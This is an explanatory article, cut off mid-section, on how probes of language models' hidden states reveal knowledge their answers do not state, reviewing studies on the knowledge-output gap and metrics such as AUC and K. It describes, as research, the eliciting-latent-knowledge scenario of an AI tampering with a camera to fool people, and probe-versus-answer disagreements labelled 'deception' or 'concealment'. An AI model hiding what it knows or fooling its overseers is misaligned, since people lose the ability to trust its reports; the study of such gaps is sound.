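# Knowledge that language models hold but do not state, and how it changes with model size

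## Hidden states, probes and stated answers: the terms of the question

A language model is a program trained to continue text, and people usually judge what it knows by what it writes. Researchers can also examine the numbers it computes before answering, which sometimes indicate a different answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers ranked the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", first. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

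Researchers call such a classifier a probe. The knowledge-output gap is the difference between how well a probe identifies correct answers and how well the model's own output does. Researchers measure both in several ways, and the choice of measure can change the gap considerably.

### From text to an answer

The model first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors, each layer mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vector for one position in the text at one layer is called a hidden state. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, worked with two models that each have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

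To pick the next token, the model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last position. From it the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits z into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the user sets. If the only possible tokens are YES, with a logit of 2, and NO, with a logit of 1, then at T = 1 YES has a probability of 0.73 and NO has 0.27. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it always outputs YES. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it outputs NO about 27% of the time. At T = 2, this rises to about 38%.

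The difference between the two logits, here 1, is the logit margin. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state h, so the margin is also a weighted sum, m = u · h, where u is the difference between the two sets of weights. If the model may only answer YES or NO, greedy decoding gives YES when m is above zero and NO when it is below. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, point out that each step, from the hidden state to the margin and from the margin to a word, can lose but never add information about the right answer. So it is no surprise that some gap exists between what the hidden state holds and what the model answers. The open questions are how big the gap is and where it arises.

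When an answer is several tokens long, greedy decoding can miss the most probable one because it commits to one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the question and the tokens so far. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 but leads to three equally likely answers, each with probability 0.2, while another has probability 0.4 and leads almost surely to a single answer with probability 0.36. Greedy decoding picks the first token and ends on one of the less probable answers. Azaria and Mitchell describe a similar problem. Few true endings remain once a sentence begins "Pluto is the smallest", and GPT-4 (in its March 2023 version) finished it with a false claim about dwarf planets, of which Pluto is one of the largest.

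The measured gap depends on the decoding method. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a set of hard factual questions. On average, greedy decoding gave the right answer 21.2% of the time, an answer picked at random from samples at temperature 1 was right 13.3% of the time, and the most probable of 1,000 samples was right 22.3% of the time. The same probe would therefore show a much larger gap when compared with random samples than with greedy decoding.

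### How a probe works

A linear probe gives each number in a hidden state h a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and squashes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The value p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Training the probe changes only its weights w and constant b, not the language model.

A simplified example uses hidden states with only two numbers. A correct answer produces (1.0, 0.3) and an incorrect one produces (0.2, 0.9). The probe starts with all weights at zero, so it scores both at 0.5. Logistic regression, the usual training method, then moves the weights towards the hidden states of correct answers and away from those of incorrect ones, in proportion to the error on each. The error is 0.5 on both, so a first step of size 1 gives w = 0.5 × (1.0, 0.3) − 0.5 × (0.2, 0.9) = (0.4, −0.3), with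 b still at zero. The correct answer now scores 0.58 and the incorrect one 0.45. Suppose many more steps, over many more examples, end at w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The test uses two hidden states that were not in the training data. A correct answer at (0.9, 0.1) gives a total of 1.2 and a score of 0.77, and an incorrect one at (0.3, 1.1) gives −1.0 and a score of 0.27.

Real probes do the same with thousands of numbers. The recipe in *LUMOS* (2026) is typical:

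- For each question, take one correct answer and one incorrect answer, the latter from the model's own output where possible.
- Run the question and answer through the model and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
- Train a separate logistic regression for each layer.
- Pick the layer that does best on a development set, and report results on a separate test set.

The separate test set is needed because a classifier with this many inputs can partly memorise its training examples. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the true and false labels at random, their classifier still fitted 62.5% of the shuffled training labels, compared with 86.4% of the real ones. Gekhman and colleagues also warn that if researchers invent the wrong answers, the model will often assign them low probability, and the probe may learn to detect improbable answers instead of incorrect ones.

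### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier labels correctly. It depends on a threshold, such as labeling an answer correct when its score is above 0.5. AUC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Six made-up scores show how much the two measures can differ.

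| Answer | Score | Actually correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes |
| B | 0.90 | yes |
| C | 0.85 | yes |
| D | 0.75 | no |
| E | 0.70 | no |
| F | 0.60 | no |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels all six answers correct, and its accuracy is 50%. But the AUC is 1, because the correct answer has the higher score in all nine pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases accuracy to 100% without changing any scores. If D had scored 0.87, it would have scored higher than C, and the AUC would have dropped to 8/9, or 0.89.

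Azaria and Mitchell saw a milder version of this. On 245 sentences that one of their models had written, their classifier for one layer had an AUC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold, about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%.

The same thing can happen to a model's own answers. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid. It answered YES to every one, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states reached an accuracy of 89.8% and an AUC of 0.964. The gap in accuracy is therefore about 40 points. Subtracting the model's accuracy from the probe's AUC would give 46 points, but AUC measures how well the probe ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones, not how many it classifies correctly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) defines the gap as probe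 accuracy minus output accuracy on the same items. Gekhman and colleagues reserve "hidden knowledge" for a stricter case, in which answers can be ranked better from hidden states than from any score computed from output probabilities.

Some figures come only from questions the model got wrong, so they do not measure the gap. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe picked the right candidate in 73.9% of trials where the model had output the wrong one, against about 2% by chance. This is good evidence that the information was there, but the model's own score on these trials is zero by construction, and the 73.9% cannot be read as an average over all questions.

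The AUC also depends on which answers are compared. If researchers pool answers from many questions, a probe can score well just by detecting easy questions, which the model usually gets right. Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question prevents this. The choice made a large difference in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026). Early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty when answers were pooled across questions, but they still separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

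### Three ways of asking

The model's own performance, the other side of the gap, depends on how researchers ask the question. In generation, the model is asked "Who was the first president of the United States?" and answers freely. In selection, it chooses from a list, such as Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson. In verification, it judges whether a proposed answer, "George Washington", is true or false. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the source of this example, uses all three methods.

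Generation is usually the hardest. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), this is because verification is a choice between a few tokens, while generation needs a whole sequence drawn from the full vocabulary, and the difficulty compounds with each token. Guessing also helps less in generation, since it gets 50% on balanced true/false questions and 25% with four options, but close to nothing when the model must name a bus manufacturer unaided.

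The Volvo question shows how this affects the gap. Gekhman and colleagues compared two correct answers with four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. The model was more likely to generate the correct answer than the incorrect one in three pairs. When they asked the model to verify each answer, its probability of "correct" ranked the correct answer higher in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. The probe's lead is therefore five pairs over generation and three over verification, for the same model and question. Verification gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers.

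A model selecting from a list only needs to find the best option. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, even for their largest model. A model may recognize that Washington is a better answer than Michael Jackson and still be poor at judging whether a single answer, considered alone, is right.

### Where the question came from

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave this problem its name. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans would tamper with a camera so that the diamond appears to be there when it is gone. To predict that footage correctly, the system must in some sense represent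 the tampering, but the footage does not reveal it.

The obvious remedy is to train an extra part of the system, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But people can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two kinds of reporter would fit those answers equally well. One is a "direct translator", which puts what the system has computed into human terms. The other is a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and is therefore wrong exactly when the footage fools people. Any mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. A probe is a very simple reporter with the same weakness, because its labels also come from questions that people can already answer.

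Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters whether an answer they had just produced was true, and measured the probability that each model gave to "true". Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. The researchers took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. *UQ* (2025) shows the same pattern in newer models, whose accuracy at checking answers to 500 hard exam questions rose faster than their accuracy at answering them as the models became more capable. Both results compare two kinds of output, so neither settles whether the gap between hidden states and output widens.

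Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, through an added output, whether they would get a question right before answering it. The predictions reached an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 on a passage-completion task when the models had been trained on trivia alone. The method resembles probing, but the training changed the whole model, so the results cannot show what the original hidden states contained.

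Azaria and Mitchell did not modify the models they studied. They expected a model to track truth because truth helps to predict text. For example, a claim that the sun orbits the Earth may well be followed by a sentence describing it as an old misconception. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer of each model, it averaged 71% accuracy for one and 83% for the other. Prompting the first model with a few labelled examples gave an average accuracy of no more than 56%. The classifier was a small neural network, not a linear probe. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, had already been used to look for truth in hidden states without labels.

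Later work suggests that the 2023 result may not extend to the errors models make themselves. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the result closely, then tested the method on models' own answers to trivia questions, keeping questions where about half of ten attempts were right. Average accuracy stayed below 60% at every layer they tested. Many of the original false sentences were made by swapping in a random value, such as an atomic number of 34 for hydrogen, and were less plausible than the errors models actually make.

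### Three explanations

Current work offers three explanations of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues argue that models hold knowledge that appears neither in their answers nor in the probabilities behind them. Villuri and colleagues find that, in their tests, the right answer mostly does reach the output. The logit margin ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones, but a badly placed threshold makes the model answer YES in nearly every case. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, attribute the gap to recall failure, in which a model can reproduce a fact in a context like its training text but cannot give it when asked directly. These explanations can overlap, and different questions may call for different ones, but they differ on points that experiments can check. Experiments can test whether the logit margin ranks answers as well as a probe does, and whether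 a better cue or some reasoning before the answer brings out what a direct question does not. They can also test whether the probe detects something the model uses or something that merely accompanies correct answers, and whether the gap narrows or widens as models grow.

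## The case that models hold knowledge their answers never express

Gekhman and colleagues found that for about 9% of their questions, a score based on a model's hidden states ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. This is the strongest evidence that models hold knowledge their answers never express. It depends on defining knowledge only by how a score ranks the possible answers to a question.

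### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

The definition starts from a single fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A question about this fact has many plausible answers, meaning answers of the right type. Some are correct ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and the rest are not ("London"). A scoring method gives each answer a number, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher number:

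K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (correct answers × incorrect answers)

A tie counts as a failure. The full definition also averages K over different phrasings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 when K is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single pair in the wrong order makes K* 0.

K is closely related to AUC, but it is computed separately for each question, so a probe cannot raise it by telling easy questions from hard ones. A probe also cannot score well just by detecting that the model is unsure, because a sign that one answer is wrong does not identify the right one.

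An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an internal score can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

average K of an internal score > highest average K of any external score + Δ

where Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences. A single internal score can show that hidden knowledge exists, but it has to beat every external score. Nobody can try every external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried three:

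- **Generation:** the probability that the model produces the answer.
- **Generation, adjusted for length:** the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that long answers do not lose just for being long.
- **Verification:** the probability that the model judges the answer correct when a prompt asks it to.

The question about the Volvo B58 bus shows how the scores differ. These are the numbers for Gemma 2 9B:

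| Answer | Correct? | Generation | Adjusted for length | Verification | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
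| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" last, so it orders three of the eight pairs correctly. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which reduces the total to two. Verification ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and it ranks "Volvo" above two, so it orders five pairs correctly.

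K measures only whether the probe puts answers in the right order. Here the probe gets all eight pairs right, so K is 1, but its scores are so low that with a threshold of 0.5 it would have labelled all six answers incorrect.

### Three models and 1,700 questions

Gekhman and colleagues took their questions from a dataset based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They kept four of the 24 kinds of question: who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. Each of these questions has one clear answer that is hard to guess. The researchers left out questions about capital cities, for example, because there are only about 200 capitals to choose from.

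The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of about 1,700 test questions, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. Wrong answers sampled from the model, such as "BMW", are harder to tell from the correct one than most names on a random list of companies would be. On 64% of questions, the dataset's answer did not appear among the samples, so the researchers added it by hand. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions on which every sampled answer was correct, since these had no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare.

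A second language model, Qwen2.5 14B from Alibaba, judged which answers were correct. Exact text matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the kind of question, because people and companies go by several names. The researchers checked 1,080 of the judge's decisions by hand and estimated that it missed almost no correct answers and that 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were correct.

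The internal score came from a linear probe that read the hidden state after the question and a proposed answer. If researchers train a probe on a model's own answers, labeled correct or incorrect, most of the correct examples come from questions the model knows and most of the incorrect ones from questions it does not know. The probe could then succeed by detecting whether the model knows the answer, without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. So Gekhman and colleagues trained almost entirely on facts the model probably knew. They kept questions that greedy decoding got right and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model at temperature 2. They did not test how much this precaution changes the results. The training set had 2,000 questions, none of which appeared in the test set, and training on 1,000 worked nearly as well.

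The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and question type, and every difference was statistically significant. Its lead over the best external score averaged 40% in relative terms, so if the best external score put half of the pairs in the right order, a 40% lead would mean the probe got 70% right. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training data, training methods or architecture may explain the difference, but did not investigate it.

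Verification was always the best external score, and Llama's gap was small because it did well on verification. The probe's lead over Llama's two generation scores was considerably larger. So some of the knowledge that seems hidden when a model answers freely shows up when someone asks it to check an answer.

The comparison with verification also rules out a badly placed threshold as the cause of the gap here, though Villuri and colleagues give that explanation for the gap in their own logic task. The prompt asked the model to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and the researchers computed the probability of "A" from these two tokens alone. This probability ranks answers in the same order as the logit margin between the two tokens, and moving the threshold doesn't change that order. The probe still ranked the answers more accurately. A better external score might close the gap, particularly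 one trained on labelled examples, as the probe was.

### Correct answers that never come out

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used these questions to see how unlikely a model can be to give an answer it knows. When they added the dataset's answer to the candidates, the share of questions with a K* of 1 rose for the probe in all 12 combinations. It never rose for generation probability, as expected, because an answer that fails to appear in 1,000 samples nearly always has a very low probability.

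They report two figures for such cases, 9% and 7.2%. The 9% figure covers questions where the dataset's answer never appeared among the samples but the probe scored it above every incorrect candidate. The 7.2% figure covers questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording, the model gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%, and K* was 1. The limit on probability can hardly explain the difference, since 1,000 samples would miss an answer with a probability of 1% only about once in 23,000 tries. The difference probably comes mostly from questions like the Volvo one, where "Volvo Buses" never appeared but "Volvo" did.

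Either figure is hard to explain if the probe only measures how likely the model is to give an answer, because the probe ranked these answers first even though they were among the least likely candidates. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

The same probe can also choose an answer. The researchers let it pick the highest-scoring of the 1,000 samples and measured how often the result was correct:

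| Percentage of questions answered correctly | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Probe picks from the samples | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe picks, with the true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice from the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The usable gain is small. On average, the probe improved accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over greedy decoding, and just taking the most probable sample improved it by about one. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0% only when the researchers supplied the true answer, which nobody could do in practice. Still, that increase means that on roughly another 8% of questions, the probe would have chosen the right answer if the model had produced it.

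In the last row of the table, by contrast, the samples contained a correct answer on 44.3% of questions, but the probe chose one on only 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the correct answers the probe did not choose were lucky guesses, which are likely to turn up somewhere in 1,000 attempts. If so, those answers did not reflect knowledge that the probe should have detected.

Gemma had the largest gap in K, but the probe improved its accuracy least, by one percentage point. K counts every pair, while accuracy depends only on which answer is ranked first, so a probe can rank many more pairs correctly without improving the final choice much. The 57% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much better Gemma could answer.

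Gekhman and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters, because sampling and judging so many answers takes a lot of computing power. *LUMOS* covers models from 7 to 32 billion parameters and finds that a similar gap on rare facts narrows with size. *Inside-Out* also used only one phrasing of each question, although the definition calls for several, and it did not check related facts, such as whether a model that knows the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. One mislabelled answer can change K* from 1 to 0 or back, so the 9% and 7.2% figures are less reliable than the averages of K. However, Gekhman and colleagues tried only one simple kind of probe, and a better one might find more hidden knowledge.

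### Where in an answer the signal lies

Several of the same researchers had already found signs of hidden knowledge in a wider range of tasks. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic word problems, common-sense reasoning and film reviews. They let the models answer at length, as they would in normal use, and examined where in the text a probe works best.

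Orgad and colleagues probed the exact answer tokens, whereas most earlier probes read the last token of the answer or of the question. The exact answer tokens are those that would change whether the answer is correct if they were changed, such as the tokens of "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer tokens raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on arithmetic. The gain on trivia was smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama, from 0.81 to 0.83. A probe at the wrong token can therefore greatly underestimate the knowledge a model holds.

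But a high AUC in Orgad and colleagues' study is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than a high K, because they pooled answers to different questions. On trivia, a probe at the end of the question already had an AUC of 0.76 for the instruction-tuned Mistral, before the model had written anything. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) separates this kind of information, which any model could pick up by reading the question, from knowledge that only the answering model has. Output probabilities also sometimes do as well as the probe. For Llama 3 8B without instruction tuning, both the probe and the lowest token probability within the exact answer had an AUC of 0.82 on trivia.

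Another experiment avoids the problem by comparing answers to the same question. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the questions by the pattern they saw. On some, a model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time. On others it alternated between a right and a wrong answer, or gave more than ten different ones. Then they let the probe choose among the 30. For the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on trivia, the percentages of correct answers were:

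| Pattern in the 30 samples | Greedy decoding | Random sample | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the correct answer | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| Mostly one wrong answer, but the correct one at least once | 11 | 15 | 53 |
| A correct and a wrong answer about equally often | 32 | 45 | 78 |
| More than ten different answers, the correct one at least once | 23 | 19 | 56 |
| All questions | 63 | 64 | 71 |

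One of the questions was which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once, but the probe picked "Blaenavon".

Greedy decoding does badly in the second row partly because the researchers included only questions on which the model mostly gives one wrong answer. A random sample is the fairer comparison because it shows how often the model gives the correct answer. Random sampling was right 15% of the time, while choosing answers with the probe was right 53% of the time. This is good evidence that a probe can identify a correct answer from the model's hidden states even when the model rarely gives that answer.

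The effect depends on the model and the task. For Mistral 7B without instruction tuning, the probe's choices on trivia were correct 62% of the time, compared with 63% for greedy decoding. On arithmetic, the probe raised the same model's accuracy from 25% to 60%, while choosing the most frequent of the 30 answers gave 49%.

Hidden states also contain some information about how much a model's answers vary when it is resampled. Using the hidden states from the greedy answer alone, a probe could predict whether a model would give many different answers, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.90 on trivia. It was much worse at identifying questions on which the model would repeat the same wrong answer, with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.67. Resampling cannot reveal these repeated errors, so a warning from the hidden states would be most useful for them.

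### Several signals of truth

Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several signals of truth, each tied to a skill. If hidden states contained one general signal instead, researchers could train a probe once and use it everywhere. The team trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, as earlier studies had found. But most of the advantage disappeared when the team subtracted what output probabilities could achieve without a probe. The remaining advantage was mainly between tasks that need similar skills. A probe trained on one set of factual questions worked on another, and the same was true among common-sense tasks.

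Later studies disagree about how general the signals are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) supports Orgad and colleagues. It found that across seven datasets, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different directions in the hidden states, and that more complex probes did not help. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, reports that probes trained on simple statements generalise well to question answering, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated.

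Differences between tasks may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), earlier work found that probes transfer well between logical variations of simple statements but less well to harder exam and trivia questions. The paper's own experiments, which vary a task's difficulty while keeping its subject fixed, also show that probes are more fragile than researchers had assumed.

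*Inside-Out* trained and tested its probe on the same four kinds of question, so none of this undermines its result. It does limit how the result can be used, because a probe that finds hidden knowledge about record labels may be useless for arithmetic.

### Comparing numbers

The knowledge discussed so far is mostly facts that models learned in training. Two studies from 2026 find a similar but much larger gap for conclusions that a model can work out from the prompt.

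Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly between 50% and 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Linear probes on their hidden states were right between 93.5% and 98.9% of the time. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, so the difficulty came from the change in notation.

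The hidden states appear to contain the comparison as well as the two numbers. Yuchi and colleagues trained other probes to estimate the size of each number, and on their synthetic questions the estimates for Mistral 7B were typically off by about 2.3%. Comparing these estimates was no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. A probe trained directly on which number was larger did better. For four of the seven models it did much better, so those models had probably compared the numbers before they gave the wrong answer.

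Some of the stated answers did not depend on the numbers in the question. Yuchi and colleagues included one solved example in the prompt and ran the test with the example's two numbers in both orders. In each version, Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position as the example's correct answer. Its accuracy was 50.8%, while the probe's was 98.4%. All the models improved when the prompt included up to five examples in which the position of the correct answer varied, but they still did poorly when the numbers were close.

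The comparison also favours the probes, which learned from 8,000 labelled problems while the models saw one example. When the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the same problems, the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, compared with 96% for probes on the original models. Fine-tuning also changes the hidden states, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that much of the original gap arose because the models had little training on the task. Adding the probe's training objective to the fine-tuning raised the models' accuracy to 95%.

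Yuchi and colleagues note that their questions were synthetic and followed a single template, and that they could not probe larger models. GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, answered correctly 94% of the time, which leaves little room for a gap between knowledge and answers like the one in the small models.

### Causes that contradict common sense

*Causal Tongue-Tie* uses questions whose premises conflict with everyday knowledge. One describes a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and the model has to answer from that description. Qwen2.5-7B answered "No" where the description implied "Yes", but a probe on the same hidden state gave "Yes". Across nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes were right on at least 96.9% of 80 such questions, while the models' own answers were right on between 35% and 52.5%.

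The probe learned only from questions that agree with common sense, so it could not have succeeded by learning to reverse the usual answer. Control probes with randomly assigned labels reached only 64% to 69%. The gap also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning cannot be the whole cause.

It is less clear that the probe detects causal direction in general. Ding and Zhang, who ran the study, acknowledge that the labels in the main test partly overlap with the format of the question. When they trained a probe on one wording and tested it on another, average accuracy fell to 67%. They also built stricter questions that separate real causes from mere correlations and shared causes. On these, both Qwen2.5-14B and its probe were right every time, which confirms that the information is present but shows no gap between what the model holds and what it answers.

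Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy depended heavily on the form of the question. It was right 26% of the time when asked yes or no whether one thing caused another, but 98.8% of the time when choosing between options A and B, which gave opposite causal directions. By the definition in *Inside-Out*, this knowledge is not hidden, because the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" identify the right answer about as well as the probe does.

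## The case that the right answer reaches the output and is lost at the last step

If Qwen2.5-7B can answer a causal question in one format and not in another, some "hidden" knowledge may reach the output and be lost only at the last step. Villuri and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. They attribute the wrong answers in their logic test mainly to a badly placed threshold between YES and NO. This explains many yes-or-no judgments well, but it cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

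### Disagreements between probes and answers

Some early work compared the gap to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined whether that comparison fits. They took two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and compared the models' answers with those of linear probes on three sets of questions, each with two possible answers. In one of their examples, a model gave "yes" a probability of 70% when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while the probe favoured "no". They sorted such disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were:

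- **Confabulation:** the model is confident in a wrong answer, and the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the model is confident in a wrong answer, and the probe is confident in the right one. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because they do not claim that the model intends anything.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.

The probes were more accurate in all six comparisons, but often only slightly:

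| Percentage correct | Yes-or-no questions | Science exam questions | True-or-false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, own answers | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, own answers | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

"Deception" was common only for the true-or-false claims, where the probes also made many errors. On the other two sets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Averaging the model's and the probe's predictions was sometimes more accurate than using either alone. On the science questions, averaging raised GPT-J's accuracy to 90.5%, so the model's answers contained some information that the probe had missed.

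Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer a 70% probability, that answer is right about 70% of the time. GPT-J's probes were close to calibrated on all three sets, but its own answers were close only on the science questions.

However, calibration depends both on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones and on how far they lean towards one answer overall. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that calibration measures alone could not distinguish models that differed in these two respects. GPT-J's 50.4% on true-or-false claims is ambiguous in the same way. The model may have been unable to tell true claims from false ones, or it may have ranked them fairly well but called nearly all of them true. Liu and colleagues also used only one prompt per experiment, and thought better prompts could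 change the pattern considerably, especially for these claims.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues' logic test can separate these two possibilities. They took 600 arguments from an existing collection that covers 30 forms of logical argument, each 8 to 16 steps long, on 20 topics. In separate trials, the model saw each argument's premises with a valid conclusion or with an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning, and had to judge whether the conclusion was valid. For example, one valid conclusion is that an application builds successfully and a module counts as tested, and the invalid version swaps the application and the module.

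Qwen3-0.6B answered YES in all 1,200 trials. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions that the researchers made with fixed rules, and changing the order of the two options in the prompt made no difference. Its answers therefore contain no information about which conclusions are valid.

The researchers trained a probe on 29 of the 30 forms and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every form, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a form it had already seen. Its AUC was 0.964. They also scored the same trials by the logit margin between YES and NO, which needs no trained probe, and got an AUC of 0.887. Counting the words that a conclusion shares with its premises gave only 0.759.

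So the model's output distinguished valid from invalid conclusions fairly well, with invalid ones typically having lower margins. But the model never answered NO, because every margin was above the threshold of zero. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above it.

Some of the signal comes from how plausible a conclusion sounds rather than from logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion used the same words with their roles reversed, such as who did something and to whom. For these conclusions, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the model had computed more than plausibility.

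### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

A model that always gives the same answer may do so for different reasons. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the AUC of the margin with the AUC of a probe. In the made-up examples below, a model judges two valid and two invalid conclusions. All the margins are above zero, so it answers YES four times and is right twice.

| | Margins, valid | Margins, invalid | Probe scores, valid | Probe scores, invalid | AUC of margin | AUC of probe |
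|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscalibration** | 6, 5 | 4, 3 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Concealment** | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Absence** | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When a model is miscalibrated, its margins are in the right order and only the threshold is wrong. Moving the threshold from 0 to 4.5 makes all four answers correct and requires no access to the model's internals.

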